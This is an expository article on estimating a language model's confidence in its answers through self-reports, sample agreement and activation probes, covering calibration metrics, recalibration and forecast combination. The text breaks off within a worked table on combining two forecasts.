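# Combining several confidence signals from one language model into a single estimate

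## The three channels and how a confidence estimate is judged

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its wrong answers to factual questions tend to read much like its right ones. A confidence estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the estimated probability that an answer is correct. People use these estimates to decide which answers to accept and which to check first.

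A language model's confidence in an answer can be estimated through three channels. A user can ask the model how sure it is, ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, or train a small classifier on the network's internal activity. The channels often give different numbers for the same answer. Statisticians have studied how to combine several forecasts of one event into a better one since the 1960s, and their work is the natural starting point for combining the channels.

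### What a confidence score estimates

Write x for the question, a for the answer the model gave, and y for its mark: 1 if correct, 0 if wrong. The quantity to estimate is

Pr(y = 1 | x, a),

the probability that this answer to this question is correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, set the same target for the scores they compare. The a matters. A model may get a certain question right on half its attempts, so that 0.5 is a fair score for the question, while each particular answer it gives is either right or wrong. For the same reason the probability only means something across many answers: of all those that score 0.8, about 80% should turn out correct.

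Grading errors affect every measure of confidence, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and first graded the answers by matching them against a list of accepted strings. They then checked the apparent errors by hand, found several that were correct (such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell"), and dropped one disputed question. These changes raised accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet.

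### One question read three ways

Take the question of the year in which the Suez Canal opened, and suppose a model answers 1869, which is right.

Self-reported confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the number or label the model writes when the prompt asks how likely its answer is to be correct. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt: "Answer the question and provide your confidence (0–100)." If the model writes 95, the score is 0.95. This channel needs only text input and output, so it works on any commercial model, and it adds a few tokens to the output.

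Sample agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the answer being scored. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the answer being scored is 1869, and ten further runs give 1869 seven times, 1859 twice and 1871 once, the score is 0.7. This channel also needs only the model's text, but the ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one answer and allow only eleven possible scores. Matching is easy when the answer is a year, but a program has to compare meanings to match "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris".

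The probe score comes from the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces at every token. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, that turns one of these lists into a probability that the answer is correct. Researchers fit the weights beforehand on answers already marked correct or incorrect. Suppose the probe returns 0.8. Running a probe adds almost no computation, but it requires marked answers and access to the activations, which many commercial models do not offer. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a self-report takes one run of the model, k samples take k runs, and a probe takes about one run.

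The three channels gave one correct answer scores of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.8. The self-report's 0.95 was closest to 1, but a channel that returned 0.95 for every answer would have done just as well here, so judging a channel requires many answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

The next table gives the marks of ten answers, six of them correct, with three invented scores for each.

| Answer | Mark | Constant | Two-level | Overconfident |
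|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | correct | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 3 | correct | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 4 | correct | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 6 | correct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 7 | correct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

A score is calibrated if answers with score p are correct a fraction p of the time. The two-level score is calibrated, since four of the five answers at 0.8 are correct and two of the five at 0.4 are. The constant score is also calibrated, since it is always 0.6 and six of the ten answers are correct. The overconfident score is badly miscalibrated, because none of the four answers at 0.85 is correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and the overconfident score is the only one of the three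 that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by score, often ten or fifteen bins, take the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / N) × |share correct in bin − mean score in bin|.

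For the overconfident column this is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. With real data the result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins, and the plots differed drastically. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically, assuming that a higher score never means a lower chance of the event.

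AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. With the two-level score, the correct answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, which gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71. The constant score ties every pair and gets 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every number in a column would leave it unchanged.

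The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between score and mark,

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and lower is better. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability, and only that, gives the best expected result. ECE has no such property.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Two-level | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
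| Overconfident | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The perfect ranking gets the worst Brier score, behind even the constant.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Allan Murphy, writing in a meteorology journal, split the Brier score into parts that explain results like these. Suppose a score takes a limited set of values Pₖ. Let nₖ be the number of answers with score Pₖ, fₖ the share of them that are correct, and b the base rate, the share correct among all N answers. Within group k the mean squared error is (Pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ), the miss of the score plus the spread of the marks around their own average. The weighted average of fₖ(1 − fₖ) over all groups equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of the fₖ around b. Putting the two together gives

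Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b),

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability, despite its name, is an error, and zero is ideal. Resolution grows as the groups differ more in how often they are right. Uncertainty depends on the base rate alone. The two-level score has reliability 0, resolution 0.04 and uncertainty 0.24, hence 0.20. The overconfident score has the largest possible resolution, 0.24, but a reliability term of 0.29 more than cancels it.

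Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets reliability as the amount the Brier score would fall if every Pₖ were replaced by the matching fₖ, and resolution as how much better those corrected values score than always stating b. Miscalibration can therefore be repaired, given enough marked answers. For example, relabelling 0.95 as 1 and 0.85 as 0 makes the overconfident score perfect. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the decomposition to every strictly proper score and shows that a forecast computed from another forecast alone can never have more resolution than the original. Raising resolution therefore requires new information, which a second channel might supply.

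A model that always states its base rate has one group, with P = f = b, so reliability and resolution are both zero and the Brier score is b(1 − b). The model is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its constant confidence gives no reason to check one answer before another. Its Brier score can still be low, for example 0.09 at 90% accuracy. For Sonnet in the Meyer study, always stating the base rate would give a Brier score of about 0.074. Sample agreement from three extra answers scored 0.148, which is twice as high and therefore worse, even though its AUROC was 0.79.

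Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder form of the problem in real scores. They measured all three channels in five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on trivia and mathematics. All three scores were available for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of these correctly. The last row below follows from that base rate.

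| Channel | ECE (15 bins) | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sample agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

The self-report has the best ECE of the three channels but the worst Brier score. Its ECE is low because it stays near the base rate. This is probably due in part to Ghosh and colleagues having already recalibrated the self-reports, none of which exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. The probe is used here to estimate whether an answer is correct, but Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether samples would disagree. It used activations from before the model answered, so it had no access to the answer itself.

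No channel is best in every study. In the Meyer study, self-report had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for sample agreement. Hobelsberger and colleagues found the opposite order on trivia with a much smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, where self-report scored 0.700 and a measure of how similar five samples were scored 0.793. On school mathematics, the same model's self-reported confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right, and self-report ranked them barely better than chance (0.548). Self-report may be better in stronger models, but the Meyer study had only eight or nine errors per model, and its agreement score was crude because it used only three samples.

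A confidence score can do well on all these measures without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and a score that tracked the difficulty of the question but ignored the answer. The score had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

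### Why combine the channels

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who observed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. The modern literature starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which mixed two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the mixture could have a lower mean squared error than either. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) names work by Reid from 1968 and 1969 alongside theirs. Bates and Granger objected to picking the better forecast and discarding the other, which "nearly always contains some useful independent information". One forecast may use variables that the other ignores, or it may assume a different relationship between the variables. They warned that in the second case the mixture won't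 necessarily beat the better forecast.

Combining the three channels is more promising than their shared weights and training data might suggest, because they capture partly different information. Sampling reveals alternative answers that a single run does not show. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes beat self-report in all three subject areas it tested, so the activations seem to carry information about correctness that the stated number leaves out. There is also evidence that the channels overlap. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the self-report in models including Gemma 3 27B to a state that the network stores just after the answer and retrieves when the prompt asks for confidence. A probe at that position would presumably pick up much of the same signal.

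Combining several guesses from one person is a loose parallel. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated an experiment by Vul and Pashler and confirmed that the average of two guesses by one person tends to be more accurate than either guess. In the original experiment, averaging reduced the mean squared error from 555 for the first guess to 508 when the second guess came immediately, and from 542 to 447 when it came three weeks later. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, found a similar gain when people judged the same pairs of faces three times, though the delay between judgements made no difference and averaging across different people helped more. These results suggest that repeated guesses from one person provide some independent information, but less than guesses from different people.

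The three channels may be wrong together. Wang and colleagues consider combination unlikely to help when the forecasts rest on the same or highly overlapping information, and Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, advises mixing methods that differ substantially and draw on different sources. If training has left a false date in a network, the model may report high confidence in it and repeat it in every sample, and the activations may resemble those of a well-known fact. If all three channels score the wrong answer highly, any weighted average of them will also be high. In the Meyer study, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and in two of Sonnet's eight.

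## Getting a usable score from each channel

None of the three channels gives a usable probability straight away. The scores depend on easily overlooked choices, such as the scale in the prompt, the randomness of the samples or the labels in the probe's training data. Different choices can produce quite different scores from the same model.

### Self-reported confidence

The simplest method is to ask for a confidence score in the prompt. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven open-weight chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, adding the instruction "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100". On average, the models reported at least 95% confidence for 91.7% of their answers, and two never went below 50%. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and most of this ability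 to separate right from wrong answers came from the few answers given less than 95% confidence.

Cacioli proposes a quick check to run before relying on such scores. It rejects a self-report that takes fewer than three distinct values, falls on the same side of 0.5 more than 95% of the time, or assigns 0.5 or higher to at least 95% of the wrong answers. All seven models failed. The check would also reject a score that varied usefully between 0.6 and 1, so it makes sense to look at the AUROC as well.

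A prompt can also offer labels instead of numbers. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, gave models with about 32 billion parameters ten options, each a phrase with a range, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". A program can convert each label to the midpoint of its range. When Cacioli tried a similar scale on the smaller models, five of the seven answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, compared with between 59% and 76% with the numeric prompt. This may be because the new prompt asked about "the answer above" before the model had written one, and forbade any explanation. A new format needs a check on accuracy as well as on confidence.

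You can ask the model for its confidence in the same message as the question or in a second message after it answers. Using one message takes less compute, but with a second message you can ask about any answer, including one from a different run, which helps when other channels have to score the same answer. Yoon and colleagues mostly used one message. They also tried two-step prompts, labels alone, and numbers alone, and their main finding about reasoning models, described below, held each time.

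Small changes in the prompt's wording can change self-reported confidence a lot. Xia and colleagues wrote seven versions of the follow-up prompt, varying the scale (0–1, 0–10 or a percentage), the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and whether they offered labels. Across these versions, GPT-4o's reported confidence in one answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.70. Of the five methods they compared on nine models, self-report was the most sensitive to rewording. A correction fitted to one wording may not suit another, so it helps to choose one prompt early and keep it.

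### P(True)

P(True) is a variant of self-report that uses the network's probabilities instead of its text. The prompt shows the model the question and its own answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the network assigns to "True" as the next token, divided by the total for the two options:

P(True) = Pr("True") / (Pr("True") + Pr("False")).

If the model assigns 0.72 to "True" and 0.08 to "False", the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. The score varies continuously, so it doesn't bunch at round numbers such as 95%, but it requires token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and, according to *Not One Belief* (2026), found it fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks.

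P(True) had the highest average AUROC of the five methods that Xia and colleagues compared. It also varied with the content of the answer, which self-report often did not. In one example, GPT-4o's self-report was 0.90 for the correct answer, the ovary, and 0.95 for a wrong answer, the fallopian tube. P(True) was 1.00 for the correct answer and 0.00 for the wrong one. But P(True) also varied with the wording of the original instructions, from 0.38 to 1.00 for the television answer. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* studied, P(True) ranked correct answers well but barely changed when the user asked again or agreed. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the model.

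### Sample agreement

Plain sample agreement divides the number of matching samples by K, the number of samples. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) also counts the scored answer as a match for itself, which gives (matches + 1) / (K + 1). In the Suez Canal example, where seven of ten samples repeated 1869, this raises the score from 0.70 to 0.73. An answer that no sample repeated would get 0.09 instead of 0.

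The number of samples limits how precisely agreement can be measured. If the model repeats an answer with probability p, the agreement from K samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.7 this is 0.20 with five samples, 0.14 with ten and 0.07 with forty. Halving the error takes four times the computation, so most studies use few samples. Hobelsberger and colleagues used five samples for this channel, and Ghosh and colleagues used ten. *SENECA* (2026) also used ten, following earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues.

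Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen. At temperature T, a token's chance is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the samples are nearly identical and their agreement is useless as a confidence signal. Suppose an answer is a single token, and the model assigns 0.7 to one option and 0.3 to another. At temperature 1, the first option is expected in 70% of samples. At 0.5, that share rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, even though the model hasn't changed. *HACK* (2025) reports the same tendency in Mistral models, where more wrong answers looked certain at 0.5 than at 1.

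There is no standard temperature. Hobelsberger and colleagues used 0.7, Ghosh and colleagues 0.8, and *SENECA* 1.0. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that the best value is often near 1 with many samples and lower with few. That result is for the accuracy of the majority answer, though, and the best temperature for scoring an answer could be different.

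The remaining choice is how to match answers by meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a smaller language model to estimate the probability that one text follows from another, and groups two answers if that probability is above 0.5 in both directions. A one-way test would merge "it opened in 1869" with "it opened in the nineteenth century", because the first implies the second. The two-way test has the opposite fault, since it separates "in November 1869" from "in 1869" when both are right. Xia and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o whether two answers mean the same thing.

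### Semantic entropy

Many studies turn the groups into semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the samples are. If the groups C₁, …, C_m contain shares p₁, …, p_m of the samples, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

H is zero when all K samples agree and reaches its maximum, log K, when they all differ, so 1 − H/log K gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The answers in the ten Suez Canal samples have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, H is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80, the maximum is 2.30, and the confidence is 0.65.

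| Answer to score | Agreement | Semantic entropy | 1 − H/log K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1859 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1871 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Semantic entropy is the same for every answer to a question, while agreement can differ between answers. Entropy also reflects how the other samples divide, which agreement leaves out. With 70% of samples on one answer, H is 0.61 if the rest share a single alternative and 0.94 if they split evenly among three. A single strong rival may be a worse sign than scattered slips, or a better one, and settling that requires answers marked for correctness. Agreement needs fewer comparisons. With ten samples, it takes ten comparisons with the scored answer, while grouping the samples for entropy can take up to 45. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) prefers the share of the most common answer to entropy for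 a similar reason.

Entropy also depends on the number of samples, K. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out that it cannot exceed 2.32 bits with five samples. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) found that GPT-4o's average entropy on 175 programming problems was 1.22 with five samples and 2.23 with thirty. Dividing by log K overcorrects here, because the raw value rises by a factor of 1.83 and log K by 2.11, so the normalised value falls by about 13%. Using the same K throughout is safer.

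### Training a probe

A basic probe is a logistic regression. Given a list of activations h, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w contains the weights and b is a constant.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had Qwen3-4B write a program for each of 444 tasks, and unit tests marked 40% of the programs correct. For each task, Di Cicco recorded the 2,560 activations of one layer at the last token of the prompt and rescaled each activation to mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then reduced the 2,560 numbers to a smaller set of combinations that kept 95% of their variation. Di Cicco used these to fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the program is correct, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because each training set had only about 355 tasks, and a linear classifier with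 more weights than examples can usually fit even random labels perfectly.

For the same reason, a probe's score on its own training data means little. Di Cicco trained on 80% of the tasks and tested on the other 20%, repeating this over 50 random splits. In each split, cross-validation within the training set picked the layer and the penalty strength, so the test tasks influenced neither. The mean AUROC was 0.881. The choice among the eight layers, all in the last quarter of the network, made almost no difference.

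If a data set contains several answers to each question, all the answers to a given question should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe can learn to recognise questions that the model usually gets right. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split their data by problem for this reason in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*.

The token position determines what information a probe can use. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model will answer correctly, and another at the last token of the answer to predict whether that answer is correct. The first probe gives 1869 and 1859 the same score because the model has not written either yet. It suits decisions such as whether to use more computation on a question. The second is the natural choice for scoring a finished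 answer. Alkiek and colleagues compared the second probe with three other confidence scores by deferring the lowest-scoring answers to a person. At equal deferral rates, the probe left fewer wrong answers in five of six comparisons. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model to make its activations predict correctness, so a probe on an ordinary model may do less well.

A high AUROC doesn't show that the activations contain anything special, because easy questions often look different from hard ones. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length alone reached 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation, the probe still reached 0.842, so most of its success came from something else. Subhnil and colleagues used a tougher baseline, a classifier with eleven text features such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. On long mathematical reasoning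 by Qwen3 models, their probes reached 0.81 and the text classifier 0.77 to 0.78. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as a meaningful margin. Adding the probe score to the text features improved the prediction, which is more relevant for combining signals.

### One answer and one event

Before the scores go into one formula, they should all estimate the probability that the same answer is correct. A self-report from one run may refer to 1859 while the user sees 1869, the most common answer in the samples. Semantic entropy and a probe on the prompt refer only to the question. To avoid most of these mismatches, the system can choose the answer first, then ask the model about it in a second message, count how many samples match it, and apply the probe at the answer's last token.

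The probe must also be trained on correctness labels. Ghosh and colleagues instead labeled each question by whether the semantic entropy of its samples was above the median. A probe that predicts this kind of inconsistency perfectly can still be a mediocre guide to correctness. For example, suppose a model is consistent on 60 of 100 questions, with 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and inconsistent on the other 40, with 10 right and 30 wrong. A perfect probe for inconsistency has an AUROC of 1 for its own label but 0.74 for correctness, partly because it gives the 15 consistent errors the same high confidence as the 45 consistent right answers. Such a probe mostly predicts sample agreement. It takes less compute than sampling, but adds less to sample agreement than a probe trained on correctness might.

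### Recalibrating the scores

Even when the scores refer to the same event, answers scored 0.9 may be correct 70% of the time in one channel and 95% in another. Recalibrating each channel on answers marked as correct or incorrect fixes this, usually with Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. For a raw score s between 0 and 1, one common form is

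p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × log(s/(1 − s)) + B))).

A stretches or shrinks the log-odds and B shifts them. People usually choose A and B to maximise the probability of the observed marks, although Xia and colleagues minimised the squared error. Temperature scaling, which Subhnil and colleagues used on their probe, is a simpler version with B fixed at 0. Temperature scaling shares only a name and some mathematics with the temperature used in sampling.

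Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of being correct. It starts with the share of answers that are correct at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share than the score below it, the method merges the two and gives both their average. It repeats this until no reversals remain. In the invented example below, there are 20 answers at each raw score. The mean raw score is 0.80, but only 56% of the answers are correct.

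| Raw score | Correct out of 20 | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.98 | 18 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The Platt curve, with A = 0.83 and B = −1.10, passes between the points and smooths over the dip at 0.80 as noise. Isotonic regression merges 0.70 and 0.80 but otherwise reproduces the data exactly, including any noise. With 20 answers per score, a share near one half has a standard error of about 0.11, so some of the variation is surely noise. Platt scaling is safer with a hundred or so marks, while isotonic regression can follow an irregular curve if there are many more.

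Platt scaling with a positive A preserves the order of the answers and therefore the AUROC. Isotonic regression never reverses the order, but it merges some scores into the same value, which creates ties. Alkiek and colleagues' recalibrated probe produced so few distinct values that they could not freely choose what share of answers to defer.

Neither method adds information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that isotonic regression reduced the ECE of four models' self-reports from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Their AUROCs had been only 0.53–0.60, and recalibration did not improve the ranking. In the extreme case where a model always gives 95, recalibration turns every score into the base rate.

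The marked answers should be ones the probe was not trained on, since its scores on training answers are too extreme. The final test then needs a third set. Alkiek and colleagues trained on one set, fitted the isotonic curve on a second and reported results on a third.

The marked answers should also come from questions like those the system will face. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%, but the direction of the error depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where accuracy was 59%, and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. A curve fitted to the easy sets would raise the scores, which would make the overconfidence on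 the logic puzzles worse.

### An audit of all three channels

Before comparing the three channels, Ghosh and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and pass marks. They tested each of the five Qwen2.5 models on six sets of questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics, which made 30 cells of 500 questions each. In each cell, they used 60% of the questions for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. People checked 200 of the automatic grades and agreed with 195.

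Ghosh and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in three formats. The first was an integer from 0 to 100, and the second was a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. If the formats measured the same thing, they should rank the answers similarly, so the researchers required rank correlations of at least 0.60 between them.

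| Pair of formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and five labels | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Five labels and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

Part of the failure arises because the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, and a score that barely varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. But low variation doesn't explain all of it. Under the scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should never pass. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had given 90 or more. The low correlation between the labels and the answer-or-pass format is further evidence that the format matters, at least in models of this size.

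After seeing their pre-registered results, Ghosh and colleagues designed a follow-up in which they trained probes at 21 depths and looked for the first layer where the AUROC reached 0.65. For factual recall, this was usually the first or second layer, where the network has done very little processing. In 9 of the 11 recall cells with valid probes, the early-layer probe did not outperform a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in the question and ignores their order. The probe was therefore probably detecting the kind of question, such as whether it concerned an obscure person.

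This result applies to the early layers. At its best layer, the probe beat the bag-of-words classifier in all 11 recall cells, by 0.04 to 0.13. The comparison somewhat favors the probes because it picks the best of 21 depths on the same data, but it suggests that later layers contain information that the wording of the question does not. All these figures are for predicting inconsistency, and a bag-of-words baseline for correctness would have to be tested separately.

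The audit's main comparison of calibration found ECEs too close to separate, at 0.036 for self-report, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sample agreement. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that agreement would have the lowest ECE and self-report the highest. On the 842 questions with all three scores, self-report had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. The reliability terms there were all below 0.01, so the differences in Brier score come almost entirely from resolution. Agreement beat the probe by only 0.006, too little to rank them with confidence.

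Two features of the audit limit what the Brier scores can show. The 842 questions come from only 10 of the 30 cells. Ghosh and colleagues also recalibrated each channel separately in every cell, which brings the cell's base rate into the recalibrated score. Even an uninformative self-report would then score low in hard cells and high in easy ones, and so appear to have some resolution. The correlation between self-report and probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration, mostly because the cells differ in difficulty. Much of the self-report's resolution of 0.032 may also come from these differences. If so, the audit overstates how well self-report told right from wrong within a cell.

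### Self-reports from stronger models

The Qwen2.5 models are small and date from 2024, and self-report may be the channel that has changed most since. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. The reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, while its chat counterpart GLM-4 had 0.084 and 0.675. GLM-Z1 also had better self-reports on another set of factual questions, where it was right less often than GLM-4 (57% against 64%), so the advantage did not depend on higher accuracy. The count of 33 should be treated with some caution because the published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column. This looks like a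 copying error and would affect six comparisons.

Michael and colleagues found a similar gap with the LifeEval test. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables supply the true probability. Five reasoning models had a mean ECE of 0.037, while six chat models had a mean of 0.150. Some of the chat models were much smaller or older, so reasoning is not the only possible cause. The matched pairs of Yoon and colleagues are better evidence of reasoning's effect.

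ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having seen a particular place or object. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 that random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would earn. That benchmark is lenient for an accurate model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so always stating 0.827 would have given it 0.143. Its self-reports reduced this by 28%. The one human volunteer was right less often, 70.5% of the time, but had a Brier score of 0.105, which is about half the 0.208 that a constant confidence would have given. By this measure the volunteer's confidence was more informative than the model's. More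 reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, with Brier scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

Results from later in 2026 differ between models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for all 123 answers, with a mean of 98.5, and was right 83% of the time. Fable 5 used more of the scale. The answers it scored in the 90s had a mean confidence of 94.5 and were right 95% of the time, and those it scored in the 80s were right 65% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the answers that Fable 5 scored at 90 or more were right 89% of the time, so it became slightly overconfident.

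The grader in this study sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, which exaggerates overconfidence. Across the six models, 72% of the apparent errors had a stated confidence of at least 80, but the share fell to about half after a provisional regrading. Recalibration could correct the average level of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on these questions, but the answers could still be ranked only by small differences between 90 and 100. Fable 5's self-reports are more useful for ranking. The strength of this channel therefore has to be measured for each model and type of question, and the Meyer study's AUROCs above 0.93 on trivia may not carry over to work with long documents.

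## How shared errors limit the gain from combining

The gain from combining channels depends on how good each channel is and how much their errors overlap. Bates and Granger worked out this trade-off in 1969 for two forecasts of a quantity. Their formulas need some changes to fit answers that are either right or wrong, but in both settings a channel can be informative on its own and still add nothing to a better one.

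### Two forecasts of a quantity

Suppose two forecasters predict how many passengers an airline will carry next month. Both are unbiased, which means that their errors average zero. The errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. A mixture with weight w on forecast 1 and 1 − w on forecast 2 is also unbiased, and its error has variance

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

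Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight,

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and substituting this into V gives the smallest possible variance,

V* = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The table shows the results for σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 4, in thousands of passengers.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on forecast 1 | Weight on forecast 2 | Standard deviation of combined error |
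|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 2.88 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | −0.53 | 2.84 |

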